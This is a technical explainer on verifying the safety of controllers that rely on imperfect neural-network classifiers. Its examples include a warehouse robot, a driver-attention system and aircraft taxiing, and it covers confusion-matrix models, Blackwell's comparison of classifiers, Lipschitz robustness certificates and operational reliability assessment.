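In the second case study, a car drives itself but may ask the driver to take over. A network classifies the driver as attentive, semi-attentive or inattentive, and the controller chooses among eight combinations of visual, sound and vibration alerts. The model observes the driver every four seconds and adds 1 risk point if the driver is semi-attentive and 4 if inattentive. Alerts add nuisance points, and they add more when the driver is attentive. Over a 45-minute trip, expected risk must not exceed 100 points and expected nuisance 6,000. A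 driver who stayed inattentive would exceed the risk limit in under two minutes. Both limits apply to averages over many trips, so an individual trip can exceed them.

With both checks, this system has about 69 billion possible controllers, too many to try one by one, so the study used a genetic algorithm, which repeatedly varies and combines the best candidates found so far. This algorithm finds only an approximate Pareto front, and Theorem 4 does not guarantee that such a search will do better with more checks.

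In their preprint, Calinescu and colleagues compared four set-ups: no check, each check alone, and both together. For each set-up, they averaged the distance from each point on the Pareto front for perfect perception to the nearest point on the set-up's own front. Smaller distances are better, and the two columns use different scales.

| Checks used | Robot | Driver system |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0.20 | 300.16 |
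| Confidence | 0.14 | 48.35 |
| Robustness | 0.13 | 77.85 |
| Both | 0.11 | 40.78 |

Either check alone brought a large improvement, and adding the second helped much less, partly because the two checks largely agree. In both case studies, every input that passed the stricter check also passed the other, so only three of the four possible combinations of results occurred. A second check might add more if it detected different kinds of error from the first.

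The robustness check was slightly more useful than the confidence check for the robot and clearly less useful for the driver system. In the robot study, the network classified 90% of clear situations correctly when the robustness check passed and about half when it failed. The confidence check showed a similar pattern. This shows that local robustness can help a controller determine which outputs to rely on. The study did not test whether a network with more robust outputs would lead to a better controller, or simulate an adversary who alters the inputs.

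The preprint also reports simulations of the robot's Pareto-optimal controllers on journeys of up to 10,000 waypoints. The results came closer to the model's predictions as the journeys got longer. But the training and test data came from the same simulator, so this experiment supports the calculations without showing that the data represent a real warehouse.

### The baseline that trusted the network

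The study's baseline was a set of controllers synthesised on the assumption that the network is always right. Only two of the resulting Pareto-optimal controllers met the robot's 0.9 requirement, and none met both of the driver system's limits.

These counts are based on the baseline's predicted performance. For the robot, the prediction was too pessimistic because the network raises many false alarms, according to the paper. In the hand calculation, the robot is on a collision course in 25% of encounters, but the network reports a collision course in 39%. If the baseline takes every report as true, it overestimates the danger, and some of the controllers it rejected may have met the requirement in practice.

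The baseline therefore shows that a designer who ignores the network's errors cannot rely on the predicted performance. The set-up without checks is a better reference than the baseline for judging how much safer DeepDECS makes the robot, because it already accounts for the network's error rates through an ordinary confusion matrix. The gains in the table above are relative to that set-up.

### Neither network reads camera images

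Calinescu and colleagues list the networks' inputs on the project's website. The robot's network receives five numbers: the other agent's relative position in two directions, its heading, its speed and its rate of turn. The driver network receives measurements such as eye movement, heart rate, steering angle and vehicle speed, along with information about the driver's workload and activities.

The theorems still apply to vision because they depend only on the true class, the report and the check results. The experimental results are harder to transfer to vision. In the robot's scaled inputs, a distance of 0.05 corresponds to moving the other agent by half a unit, the radius of the simulated robot. A pass therefore means the answer would stay the same under a realistic error in measuring the agent's position.

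The same radius of 0.05 is tiny for an image. A TaxiNet image contains 216,000 numbers. If they are scaled from 0 to 1, changing each by one brightness level out of 255 moves the image a distance of about 1.8, more than thirty times the certified radius. A robustness check at 0.05 would therefore cover almost none of the variation caused by clouds or shadows. The check might still separate reliable answers from unreliable ones, but that would have to be tested, and these case studies cannot settle it.

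Speed could also be a problem. In the driver system, checking one answer on a laptop took 0.2 milliseconds with the confidence check alone and up to 110.2 milliseconds with both checks. The paper considers even the longer time acceptable for many applications, because a United Nations regulation allows 30 seconds to establish that a driver is unavailable. But a camera that takes 30 images per second leaves only 33 milliseconds for each, and image networks are usually much larger than the two in the study.

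### Later work

*Conformal Safety Shielding for Imperfect-Perception Agents*, by four of the DeepDECS authors, returns to aircraft taxiing, this time with images. The network reports a set of possible states instead of a single one, calibrated to contain the true state with a chosen probability. A *shield*, a filter on the controller's actions, permits only actions that are acceptable for every state in the set. In the experiments, failures could be less likely with this shield than with one that assumed perfect perception.

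The study proved a bound on the probability of failure over a whole run, but only for perfect perception. If the aircraft starts safe, always has a permitted action, and every permitted action carries a risk of at most λ, the probability of failure within n steps is at most 1 − (1 − λ)ⁿ. For λ = 1% and thirty steps, this bound is 26%. To find the overall failure probability with imperfect perception, the study again used confusion matrices and probabilistic model checking.

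A DeepDECS controller responds only to the latest report. Another extension would let it combine several reports over time. A *partially observable Markov decision process* (POMDP) can represent such a controller. Calinescu and colleagues considered POMDPs but found that the available tools could not handle the study's combinations of requirements. *Interval POMDP Shielding for Imperfect-Perception Agents* (2026) uses POMDPs whose probabilities are known only to within a range.

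Other researchers have made the synthesis repeatable during operation. Fan and Lin (2025), in *Online Controller Synthesis for Robot Collision Avoidance*, monitor the network's accuracy on recent inputs. If it falls below 90%, they retrain the network and search for a new controller. They tested this on a similar simulated robot, whose network had learned from an unrepresentative set of examples:

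| Perception | Accuracy | Collision-free |
|---|---|---|
| Original network | 68.6% | 78.6% |
| Random guessing | 50.1% | 81.2% |
| Network with retraining and new controllers | 85.9% | 90.5% |

With the same controller, the robot collided more often using the original network than using random guessing, even though the network was much more accurate. Random guessing detects about half of all collision courses, and a network that usually outputs "clear" can detect fewer while having higher overall accuracy.

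## Does a more accurate classifier always give a stronger guarantee?

Higher overall accuracy does not always give a stronger guarantee when the controller stays the same. A classifier can make fewer mistakes than another and still cause more failures if its mistakes occur in states where the controller reacts badly to them. However, a very low error rate in every state does limit how far the system can depart from its behaviour under perfect perception. If engineers redesign the controller to suit the classifier, one classifier is sometimes at least as good as another for every possible objective, but many pairs cannot be ranked this way.

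### Rearranging TaxiNet's mistakes

TaxiNet's heading matrix can be used to test whether a more accurate classifier always gives a stronger guarantee. TaxiNet misclassified 955 right-heading images, 744 as straight and 211 as left. Two hypothetical networks differ from TaxiNet only in how they classify heading. Network A classifies all 955 images as straight. Network B classifies all 955 as left, but it correctly classifies the 91 left-heading images that TaxiNet classified as straight.

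| | TaxiNet | Network A | Network B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Heading accuracy | 70.0% | 70.0% | 70.8% |
| Right heading reported as left | 10.7% | 0 | 48.4% |
| Heading failure within two actions | 0.98% | 0.013% | 4.4% |
| Off the taxiway within three actions | 0.91% | 0.51% | 3.1% |

Network B is the most accurate of the three and the most dangerous. Network A is exactly as accurate as TaxiNet, but a heading failure within two actions is about seventy times less likely with Network A. The figures for A and B follow from the controller and dynamics that Păsăreanu and colleagues published, but do not appear in the taxiing study.

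In the two-action calculation for TaxiNet, the first needless right turn had probability 0.266. That figure is the same for all three networks, because they treat straight-heading images alike. Only the probability of the second right turn differs:

- TaxiNet: 0.339 × 0.107 + 0.001 × 0.484 = 0.0368
- Network A: 0.339 × 0 + 0.001 × 0.484 = 0.0005
- Network B: 0.339 × 0.484 + 0.001 × 0.484 = 0.1646

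Multiplying each by 0.266 gives the heading failures in the table, apart from a tiny contribution from two left turns.

Mistakenly reporting "straight" can cause a failure in some states, however. Suppose the aircraft has drifted to the far left and turned back, so it is left of the centre line and heading right. If the network now reports the position as left and the heading as straight, the controller turns right again and the heading fails. Network A causes this with probability 0.18 at each such step. An aircraft that starts on the centre line needs several actions to reach this state, so the table does not include this route to failure.

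### What one mistake costs

The Markov chain gives an exact price for each mistake. Let Vₙ(s) be the probability of failure within n steps from state s. Then

Vₙ(s) = the sum of α(s, s′) × Vₙ₋₁(f(s, g(s′))) over all estimates s′.

If the classifier reports s′ in state s, the probability of failure is therefore Vₙ₋₁(f(s, g(s′))), the failure probability of the state that the resulting action leads to. Overall accuracy weights every mistake equally, but in this formula the weight can be anything from 0 to 1, depending on the true state, the report and the time remaining.

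Experiments on automatic braking show how sharply the consequences of a classification error can change with a car's speed and distance from an obstacle. In *Compositional Falsification of Cyber-Physical Systems with Machine Learning Components*, Dreossi, Donzé and Seshia (2017) simulated a car approaching a stationary vehicle at up to 40 miles per hour from up to 60 metres away. Radar detects the obstacle within 30 metres. Beyond that range, the car relies on a camera and an image classifier. They analysed the model once with a classifier that is always right and once with a classifier that is always wrong. They call the starting speeds and distances that are safe in the first case but unsafe in the second the "region of uncertainty", and they looked for harmful mistakes only there.

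They then simulated the braking system with pictures in which the image classifier AlexNet had failed to recognise a car. The safety margin in the table is positive if the simulated car avoids a collision and negative if it does not.

| Starting speed | Starting distance | Safety margin |
|---|---|---|
| 25 mph | 40 m | −24.60 |
| 25 mph | 45 m | 7.67 |
| 27 mph | 45 m | −23.86 |
| 28 mph | 50 m | 9.93 |

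At 45 metres, a missed detection was harmless at 25 mph but led to a collision at 27 mph. Moving the obstacle sideways in the picture for the 27 mph case, so that the network should recognise it, raised the margin to 9.09. A second network, Inception-v3, failed on a picture of a car less than 5 metres away, but this made no difference because the radar already covered that distance.

Dreossi and colleagues also trained a small network to detect cows in a driving simulator, and it correctly classified 95% of 200 held-out images. They then varied the cow's position and rotation and the amount of red in the image, and found a cluster of misclassified images. Most of the simulations with misclassified images ended with the car hitting the cow. The experiment shows that a network with 95% accuracy can cause collisions, but it doesn't show how often this would happen on an ordinary drive, because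 they were searching for failures.

Some mistakes even help. In the example that Badithela and colleagues analyse, a car must stop beside a stretch of pavement if a pedestrian is there, and must not stop there otherwise. When a pedestrian is present, the classifier reports "pedestrian" with probability 10/15, "object" with probability 2/15 and "empty" with probability 3/15. The controller slows the car after "object" and speeds it up after "empty". A car that starts at ten cells per step has to slow down nine times and then stop, and "object" is as good as "pedestrian" for the first nine steps. The probability of stopping correctly is therefore

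(12/15)⁹ × 10/15 = 0.0895.

(The paper misplaces the decimal point and prints 0.895.) If only correct reports slowed the car, the probability would be (10/15)¹⁰ = 0.017. A correct stop is about five times as likely because the car also slows when the classifier mistakes the pedestrian for an object.

The same study compares classifiers with different *recall*, the share of pedestrians that the network classifies correctly, and *precision*, the share of its "pedestrian" classifications that are correct. Raising one usually lowers the other. With higher recall and lower precision, the car was more likely to stop for a pedestrian, but also more likely to stop when there was no pedestrian. The specification covers both situations, so neither score is a general measure of the guarantee. The car's speed also matters, because the network makes more classifications before a slower car reaches the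 pavement, which gives the car more chances to recover from a mistake.

### Mistakes where there is least room for them

An average over test images is especially misleading if the network makes its worst mistakes in the most dangerous states. Chakraborty and Bansal (2022), in *Discovering Closed-Loop Failures of Vision-Based Controllers via Reachability Analysis*, found this pattern in a simulated version of the taxiing system. They covered the aircraft's possible positions and headings with a grid of about a million points. At each point they rendered the camera image, ran the network and recorded the steering command. They used these commands to calculate which starting points eventually lead the aircraft off the runway, whose edge is 10 metres from the centre line.

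Some starting points were unsafe even when the calculation was repeated for an ideal network that always reports the true state, because the aircraft had no room left to turn. All of these were also unsafe with the real network, as were many others, mostly near the edges of the runway. When the aircraft is close to an edge and points away from the centre line, the camera captures little of the runway and the network's estimates are poor. If a test set contains few such images, these errors have little effect on the measured accuracy, even though they occur where the aircraft has the least room to correct them.

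A controller can also make a classifier's mistakes less harmful by combining many of its outputs. In *Safer Than Perception*, Fränzle and Hein analyse a car that may overtake an obstacle. The car divides its surroundings into grid cells. It pulls out only if it detects an obstacle in at least one of ten cells ahead and no pedestrian, car or motorcycle in the oncoming lane.

The condition for the obstacle tolerates missed detections, because one detected cell is enough. If the obstacle filled five cells and the network missed each of them independently one time in three, it would overlook the whole obstacle with probability (1/3)⁵, or 0.4%. The condition for the oncoming lane is far more sensitive to false alarms. It consists of 635 separate checks, and a single false alarm blocks the manoeuvre. With an independent false-alarm rate of only 0.1% per check, an empty lane would appear blocked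 47% of the time. (These error rates are illustrative, and errors in neighbouring cells are unlikely to be independent in practice.)

Fränzle and Hein propose rewriting such conditions automatically. Their method permits justified manoeuvres as often as possible while keeping the probability of a wrongly permitted manoeuvre below a chosen limit. They suggest that improving detection rates alone may not be the most effective way to make the whole vehicle safe.

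### A bound that needs only an error rate

An error rate can still support a proof without any knowledge of what each mistake costs. Suppose that in every state, whatever has happened before, the estimate is wrong with probability at most ε. Compare the real system with an imaginary one that has perfect perception and meets the same random disturbances. The two behave identically until the first wrong estimate. The real system can therefore fail within N steps only if the imaginary one also fails or at least one of the N estimates is wrong. The probability that all N estimates are correct is at least (1 − ε)ᴺ, so

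failure within N steps ≤ failure with perfect perception + 1 − (1 − ε)ᴺ.

For thirty steps, the added term is:

| Error rate ε in every state | Added failure probability |
|---|---|
| 1% | 26% |
| 0.1% | 3.0% |
| 0.01% | 0.3% |

This standard is demanding. Suppose the probability that an aircraft leaves the taxiway during thirty control steps must be below 0.001. Even if the controller never failed under perfect perception, this bound would prove the requirement only if ε were at most about 0.0033%, or one error in 30,000 images, in every state. Persistent errors, discussed in a later section, can violate the assumption that ε holds regardless of what happened in earlier steps.

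No tighter bound is possible using ε alone, because a system that makes mistakes at exactly the rate ε and crashes at its first mistake reaches this one. But most systems can survive some mistakes, so the bound can be far too pessimistic. TaxiNet does worst when the aircraft is on the far left and heading right. If position and heading errors are independent, as the study assumes, TaxiNet gets both right only 0.254 × 0.516 = 13% of the time in that state, so ε is 87%. The bound for two steps is then 98%, about a hundred times the calculated heading failure probability of 0.98%.

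Networks A and B have the same accuracy as TaxiNet in that worst state, so their bound is also 98%, but their two-action failure probabilities differ by a factor of more than 300. Retraining might also improve the proved bound by cutting ε from 1% to 0.1%, yet raise the true failure probability because the few remaining mistakes are the dangerous ones.

Engineers can tighten the bound by counting only the mistakes that change the controller's action. The same proof works because the other mistakes don't change the aircraft's course. For example, when the aircraft is to the right of the line and heading right, TaxiNet gets the position or the heading wrong 66% of the time, but the controller still makes the correct left turn 76% of the time.

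Overall accuracy cannot replace ε. A network with 99% overall accuracy might be wrong on every image from a class that makes up 1% of the test set. Images from that class may also be much more common in flight than in the test set, since the network's mistakes can steer the aircraft to positions where it sees them.

### When a correct report raises the risk

The bound compares the system with its own behaviour under perfect perception, so it supports a safety claim only if that behaviour is safe. With a badly designed controller, better perception can make the system less safe. An example comes from work on the different question of which states of a system are safer than others.

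*Monotonic Safety for Scalable and Data-Efficient Probabilistic Safety Analysis* (Cleaveland, Ruchkin and colleagues, 2021) studies a car that must brake before an obstacle. It defines *monotonic safety* as a known ordering of a system's states in which a higher state is at least as likely to stay safe. For the car, it is natural to assume that a greater distance or a lower speed is never less safe. If a coarse model allows several possible next states, the model checker can use these assumptions to save computation by keeping only the riskiest. The paper proves that this leaves the calculated minimum safety unchanged if the order holds and every run ends. In the paper's experiments, it made model checking about ten times faster.

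The assumptions that a car is safer when it starts farther from an obstacle and when it drives more slowly can both fail. In one of the paper's counterexamples, a car travels at 11 metres per second and detects the obstacle more reliably as it gets closer. It has a 31.5% chance of stopping in time from 13 metres away, but a 29.6% chance from 14 metres. In another, the car detects the obstacle half of the time, and its controller brakes gently beyond 11 metres and fully within that distance. From 20 metres away, the car has a 50% chance of stopping safely at 9 metres per second, but a 34% chance at 8. After one second, only the faster car is close enough for full braking.

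A small change to the second counterexample shows what this means for classifiers. Suppose gentle braking reduces the speed by only 1 metre per second at each one-second step. The car starts 29 metres from the obstacle at 9 metres per second, and q is the probability of detecting the obstacle at each step.

- If the car detects the obstacle at 29 metres, it slows to 8 metres per second. Two steps after the start it is 12 metres away, just outside the range for full braking, and can no longer stop in time.
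- If it misses the obstacle at 29 metres, it is 11 metres away after two steps. It then stops in time if it detects the obstacle there.

The probability of stopping safely is (1 − q) × q, where q is the probability that the detector is correct. It is 25% for q = 0.5, 9% for q = 0.9 and zero for a perfect detector. The more accurate detector makes fewer mistakes in every state but causes more collisions, because the controller responds badly to correct reports.

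This suggests when a better classifier does help a fixed controller. Two conditions are enough:

- in every state, the new classifier reports each wrong class no more often than the old one;
- in every state, the correct report leads to a next state that is at least as safe as any wrong report would lead to, judged by the failure probabilities of the old system.

Under these conditions, the new classifier only moves probability from riskier next states to safer ones. By induction, the failure probability cannot rise over any number of steps. Network B breaks the first condition, because it reports "left" more often when the aircraft is heading right. The braking example breaks the second. Overall accuracy does not show whether either condition holds.

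Engineers also need to check assumptions about which states are safer. Cleaveland and colleagues tested theirs on a small braking model in which the car starts 9 metres away at 1.2 metres per second. Of the 17 pairs of states their simplification relied on, 15 were in the expected order for every way of resolving the model's open choices. The other two were in the expected order for only 50% and 66% of those ways, probably because they lay near the controller's thresholds. The simplified model gave a minimum safety probability of 0.990 and the full model 0.986, so the simplification slightly overstated safety. In a larger experiment with the driving simulator CARLA, the simplified models predicted a lower probability of safety than Cleaveland and colleagues observed in 300 simulated runs, 20 of which ended in a crash.

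### Designing the controller around the classifier

*Counterexample-Guided Synthesis of Perception Models and Control* (Ghosh, Pant and colleagues, 2019) changes the controller instead of the classifier. Its program designs a controller using a simple model of the perception errors, then searches a simulator for situations in which the controller fails. It uses each failure to correct the error model, then designs a new controller and searches again. Ghosh, Pant and colleagues applied this method to lane keeping and automatic braking. In their experience, it improved the safety of the whole system with far less data than improving perception on its own. The program stops when it finds no further failures within a fixed number of attempts, so it does not prove that the system is safe.

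If the controller can change, the relevant question is which classifier allows the best controller. The statistician David Blackwell answered this for single decisions in the early 1950s, in his work on comparing experiments. Classifier 1 is at least as good as classifier 2 for every objective exactly when someone who sees only the reports of classifier 1 could imitate classifier 2 by adding random noise. In terms of perception abstractions, there must be a table G with

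α₂(s, r′) = the sum of α₁(s, r) × G(r, r′) over all reports r,

where G(r, r′) is the probability of replacing report r with r′. G must be the same for every true state, because the imitator does not know the true state.

One half of the result holds because anyone who can imitate classifier 2 can make the same decisions as its owner, and so achieve the same results. The other half, which is less obvious, is that if no such table exists, classifier 2 is better for at least one decision problem.

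The mobile robot from the DeepDECS study provides an example. Its network detects 91% of collision courses and classifies 78% of clear situations correctly. (The second figure is the network's *specificity*.) Compare it with an invented, more selective network that has a recall of 70% and a specificity of 99%. If a quarter of encounters are on a collision course, their accuracies are

- robot's network: 0.25 × 0.91 + 0.75 × 0.78 = 81%
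- selective network: 0.25 × 0.70 + 0.75 × 0.99 = 92%

To imitate the selective network, someone with the robot's network would keep a share a of its "collision" reports and change a share b of its "clear" reports to "collision". The two shares must satisfy

0.91a + 0.09b = 0.70
0.22a + 0.78b = 0.01.

The only solution is a = 0.79 and b = −0.21, and a probability cannot be negative. In the other direction, the equations are

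0.70a + 0.30b = 0.91
0.01a + 0.99b = 0.22,

which require a = 1.21, also impossible. Neither network can imitate the other, so neither is better for every objective.

The reason is that each network provides one kind of strong evidence, and adding noise cannot strengthen evidence. The selective network outputs "collision" 70 times as often on a collision course as when the way is clear, compared with about 4 times for the robot's network. But the robot's network outputs "clear" about 9 times as often when the way is clear as on a collision course, compared with about 3 times for the selective network.

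The table shows the practical effect in the robot model from the previous section. For each network, it gives the shortest mean journey time possible at a given level of safety, without extra checks. The figures for the selective network come from the same equations.

| Collision-free journeys | Robot's network (81% accurate) | Selective network (92% accurate) |
|---|---|---|
| 90% | 11.5 | 10.9 |
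| 97.2% | 12.3 | 22.5 |

At the study's required safety level of 90%, the more accurate, selective network gives slightly faster journeys than the robot's network. At 97.2%, it makes them more than 80% longer. Because the selective network misses 30% of collision courses, a robot using it has to wait after about 87% of "clear" reports to reach 97.2%. With the robot's network, waiting only after "collision" reports is enough to reach that level.

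TaxiNet, Network A and Network B cannot be ranked in Blackwell's sense either, because no random noise applied to one network's outputs would turn its heading matrix into another's. Network A is much safer than TaxiNet with the controller in the taxiing study, but TaxiNet would be the better choice for some other task and controller.

### From one decision to a whole run

Blackwell's theorem concerns a single decision, while an aircraft or robot makes many, each of which affects later camera images. The imitation argument still works. At every step, the new controller adds noise to classifier 1's report and passes the result to the controller designed for classifier 2. Each action then has the same probability in every true state as it would with classifier 2, so the probability of failure within N steps is also the same, even if the controller uses earlier reports. The DeepDECS proof about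 extra checks is the special case where the new controller ignores the extra check.

The argument has three requirements. The controller must be allowed to randomize, because it has to add the noise. The error probabilities must be correct. Finally, either the reports at different steps must be independent given the true states, or the imitation must work for whole sequences of reports.

Some pairs of networks remain unranked even if the robot can look repeatedly before it decides. Suppose it looks n times, with independent errors. The strongest possible evidence of a collision course is then n "collision" reports in a row. The selective network would produce these 70ⁿ times as often on a collision course as in a clear situation, and the robot's network about 4ⁿ times as often. The robot's network would still give stronger evidence that the way is clear, so neither network would rank above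 the other for any n.

The other half of Blackwell's theorem is that if neither classifier can imitate the other, each is better for some decision problem. But a particular machine may never face that problem, so one classifier could still be better for every requirement its engineers care about. To find out, the engineers have to design the best controller for each classifier and compare the results, as in the table for the robot.

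This kind of ranking also gives no assurance when the controller stays the same. A perfect detector can imitate any other detector, yet in the braking example the car never stops in time with the controller in that example. This also explains why Fan and Lin's simulated robot collided more often with a 68.6% accurate network than with random guessing. A controller can always ignore the network's reports and guess at random instead, so with accurate error rates and a controller designed for that network, the robot could have done at least as well as with random guesses.

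## What does classifier robustness add?

The confusion matrices in the preceding sections count errors on unmodified inputs. Robustness adds a proof that no sufficiently small change to a given input can alter the network's classification. In a system's safety argument, such a proof can serve as a check that predicts which classifications are correct, as a limit on the errors an attacker can cause, or as evidence about inputs close to the tested ones. Its value depends on which changes count as small, and many changes in weather or viewpoint are far too large for the proof to cover.

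### From a score gap to a certificate

A robustness certificate comes from a limit on how fast a classifier's class scores can change. A network is *L-Lipschitz* if moving the input by a distance d moves its list of scores by at most L × d, with both distances measured in a straight line. Brau, Piras and colleagues (2026), in *Lipschitz Thinking*, a tutorial on such networks, give the certified radius as

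radius = (highest score − second-highest score) / (L × √2).

The network's answer is the same for every input within a radius of g/(L√2), where g is the gap between the two scores and L limits how far the scores can move per unit of change in the input. The √2 appears because both scores can change. The shortest route to a tie lowers the higher score by g/2 and raises the lower one by g/2, a distance of √((g/2)² + (g/2)²) = g/√2. The input must move by at least g/(L√2) for the scores to move that far.

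Suppose a heading classifier gives "left" a score of 0.4, "straight" 1.9 and "right" 1.2. The top two scores are 0.7 apart, so the certified radius is 0.7/1.414 = 0.49 if L = 1, but 0.049 if L = 10.

A large gap therefore indicates robustness only if L is known and small. Brau and colleagues illustrate this with one photograph from CIFAR-10, a standard collection of small colour images. An ordinary network had a gap of 10.2 between its top class and the next, yet a change of about 0.07 to the photograph was enough to flip the classification. A network with L = 1 had a certified radius of about 0.24 for the same photograph.

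Engineers can bound L by multiplying the layers' constants, but for an ordinary network the bound is usually far too high. Ten layers with a constant of 2 each give a bound of 1,024, even if the network never amplifies a change that much. Designers of certifiable networks instead hold every layer to a constant of 1 and train the network to produce large gaps. Each certificate then takes a single run of the network. Standard attention layers, the main component of transformer networks, have no finite constant, so this method does not apply to them directly.

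There are other ways to make a network robust or to prove that it is. *Adversarial training* uses images altered to fool the network as training examples, which makes the network harder to fool but proves nothing. Formal verifiers such as Reluplex can prove the robustness of an ordinary network, but they are slow. *Randomized smoothing* adds random noise to many copies of an image and takes a majority vote. If the noise has standard deviation σ and the top two classes receive shares p₁ and p₂ of the votes, the radius is

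σ/2 × (Ψ⁻¹(p₁) − Ψ⁻¹(p₂)),

where Ψ⁻¹ is the inverse of the standard normal distribution function. For σ = 0.5 and shares of 90% and 10%, this gives 0.25 × (1.28 + 1.28) = 0.64. Smoothing works with any network, but it needs many runs per image. Because the shares are estimates from a sample, the certificate holds only with a chosen level of confidence.

Most of these proofs also assume exact arithmetic, while real computers round. In *Lipschitz-Based Robustness Certification Under Floating-Point Execution*, Murray (2026) searched for false certificates in three normally trained image classifiers and found some at radii of about 0.000002 or less, but none for test images at the usual radii of 0.141 to 0.3. Murray then altered the weights of a network that reads handwritten digits so that its rounding errors grew about a million times. The network was still 98.33% accurate, and the certifier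 approved 9,549 of 10,000 test images, but at least 24 of those certificates were false. Rounding is therefore a minor concern for a developer who trained the network, but a more serious one for a customer who received it from an untrusted supplier. Murray's own certifier allows for rounding and rejects the false certificates.

### What the certificate leaves open

A robust answer can still be wrong, so researchers report *certified accuracy*, the share of test images that a network both classifies correctly and certifies at a stated radius. *LiST* (2026) describes this as a lower bound on the share that would withstand every attack of that size. Accuracy under known attacks is an upper bound on that share, because a better attack may exist.

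The certified distance is also very short, as the comparison of the 0.05 radius with TaxiNet's images showed. Even for the much smaller CIFAR-10 images, raising every colour value by one brightness level moves the image by 0.217, which is more than the 0.141 radius Murray used. Fog, dusk or a new camera angle moves an image much further, so the certificate does not cover the network's answer on such images.

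A larger radius does not solve this problem, because pixel distance is a poor measure of similarity. Kouvaros and Lomuscio (2018), in *Formal Verification of CNN-based Perception Systems*, compared a handwritten digit with two altered copies. The brightened copy was 17.16 from the original on their distance measure, and the copy with random noise was 16.02. Any radius that includes the brightened digit also includes the noisy one, whose correct label is less clear.

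They proposed a form of *semantic robustness*, which concerns meaningful changes to the scene or the camera instead of arbitrary changes to pixels. It requires that

f(T_d(x)) = f(x) for every d in a stated range,

where T_d shifts the image, rescales it, or changes its brightness or contrast, and d sets the amount. Their method adds the transformation to the front of the network as extra layers and searches the result exhaustively for a change of answer. Brightness and contrast together need only two settings, μ and ν, because each pixel value p becomes μp + ν. Fog is harder to express this way, since its effect on a pixel depends on how far away the object in that pixel is. A new viewpoint can also reveal surfaces that the original image does not show.

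When a machine estimates its own position from images, some of these changes should alter the classifier's output. If an aircraft moves sideways, the centre line shifts in the image, and the correct class eventually changes from "centre" to "left" or "right". A network that ignored every shift would be useless for steering. Engineers therefore have to define robustness using changes that don't affect the true state, such as different lighting or dirt on the lens.

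Finally, a certificate for a test image covers only the neighbourhood of that image. Because images have thousands of pixels, a new photograph will almost never lie within 0.141 of one in the test set. A certifiable network can compute a certificate for each new photograph, so engineers can know during operation whether a particular answer is stable. But they can only estimate from test data what share of future photographs will receive a certificate.

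### A check that predicts correctness

DeepDECS, the controller synthesis method described earlier, uses a robustness check to predict whether the network's answer is right. The network was right more often on test inputs that passed the check, so the robot can act less cautiously when an input passes. The proof relies on that measured frequency and doesn't depend on whether the robustness certificates are mathematically valid. Any other check that separated right answers from wrong ones would work just as well.

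The formula for the certified radius may explain why the robustness and confidence checks in that study agreed so often. If L is the same for all inputs, an input passes the robustness check at a fixed radius when the gap between its top two scores exceeds a threshold. With only two classes, as in the robot study, a standard confidence score is also a function of that gap. When two checks apply thresholds to the same number, every input that passes the stricter check also passes the other. Calinescu and colleagues reported this pattern, although it would follow exactly only if both checks used the same scores.

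A robustness check should therefore add more to a confidence check if it measures the network's sensitivity around each input separately. According to *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026), a text on the theory of deep learning, local sensitivity bounds can be tighter than a single constant for the whole network but require more careful analysis.

### A limit on what an attacker can do

The validity of the certificate does matter against an attacker. If the network classifies an input correctly and certifies it, an attacker who can alter the input by no more than the certified radius cannot make the answer wrong. The attacker can cause new errors only on inputs that the network classifies correctly but does not certify.

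The robot model from the DeepDECS study shows what this means for a whole system. Another agent is again present with probability 0.8 and, if present, on a collision course with probability 0.25. Suppose the robot waits after every alarm and otherwise proceeds. With a miss rate of m on collision courses and a specificity of s (the share of harmless encounters that cause no alarm), the earlier formula for the collision probability becomes

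0.2m / [1 − 0.8(0.25(1 − m) + 0.75(1 − s))].

Two hypothetical networks both have a specificity of 0.9. The accurate network detects 95% of collision courses, but only 40% of all collision courses cause a certified alarm. For the robust network, these figures are 90% and 85%. An attacker who suppresses every uncertified alarm raises the miss rate from 5% to 60% for the accurate network, and from 10% to 15% for the robust one.

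| Collision probability | Accurate network | Robust network |
|---|---|---|
| No attack | 1.3% | 2.6% |
| Attacker suppresses every uncertified alarm | 14.0% | 3.9% |
| Attacker also causes an alarm in every harmless encounter | 37.5% | 13.0% |

For the accurate network, the first figure is 0.2 × 0.05/(1 − 0.25) = 0.013 and the second is 0.2 × 0.60/(1 − 0.14) = 0.140. The last row assumes that the networks certify none of their "clear" answers. False alarms add risk even though they only make the robot wait, because each wait leads to another look, at which the network may miss an agent on a collision course.

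The accurate network is twice as safe without an attack, and the robust one is more than three times as safe under the alarm-suppressing attack. The two would be equally safe on average if that attack affected about 11% of journeys. Attacks are probably much rarer than that for most robots, which favours the accurate network. But an attacker can choose when to strike, so a safety requirement may have to hold during an attack. If the requirement is a collision probability of at most 5% under alarm suppression, the certificates prove that the robust network meets it, but not that the accurate one does.

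The 14.0% figure may be too pessimistic, since an attacker can't necessarily suppress every alarm that lacks a certificate. If the best known attack reduced the accurate network's recall to 65%, the collision probability would be 8.6%, and the true worst case for alarm suppression would lie between 8.6% and 14.0%.

The general error-rate bound from the previous section would be far too loose here. If 15% of inputs in every state lacked a correct and certified answer, the bound would add 99 percentage points to the failure probability over thirty steps.

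### Evidence about nearby inputs

Robustness can also help to extend test results to inputs that nobody has tested. Zhao, Huang and colleagues (2021), in *Assessing the Reliability of Deep Learning Classifiers*, built a reliability assessment model on this idea. It estimates λ, the probability that the network misclassifies the next input it meets in operation. The model divides all possible inputs into small regions and computes

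λ = the sum of Op_i × λ_i over all regions i,

where Op_i is the probability that an operational input falls in region i, and λ_i is the network's error rate within that region. Software engineers call the first of these the *operational profile*.

If three regions receive 90%, 9% and 1% of inputs and have error rates of 0.1%, 2% and 30%, the overall error rate is λ = 0.09% + 0.18% + 0.30% = 0.57%, and more than half of the errors come from the rarest region. If that region's share grew to 10% at the expense of the first, λ would rise to about 3.3%. Weighting regions by how often their inputs occur can also guide testing. In *Detecting Operational Adversarial Examples for Reliable Deep Learning*, Zhao, Huang and colleagues (2021) argue that testers waste effort when they search for misleading inputs that the system will almost never encounter.

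The assessment has four steps:

1. Choose regions small enough that all inputs in a region have the same true label.
2. Estimate how often each region occurs by smoothing the distribution of collected data.
3. Draw random inputs from each region and count how often the network gives a label other than the true one.
4. Add up the weighted error rates and calculate a confidence bound.

The third step measures a frequency, which is not a formal proof. Dong, Huang and colleagues (2022) extend the model in *Reliability Assessment and Safety Arguments for Machine Learning Components in System Assurance* and suggest that a formal verifier could do this step instead. A cautious analyst would then count inputs in any unproven part of a region as errors.

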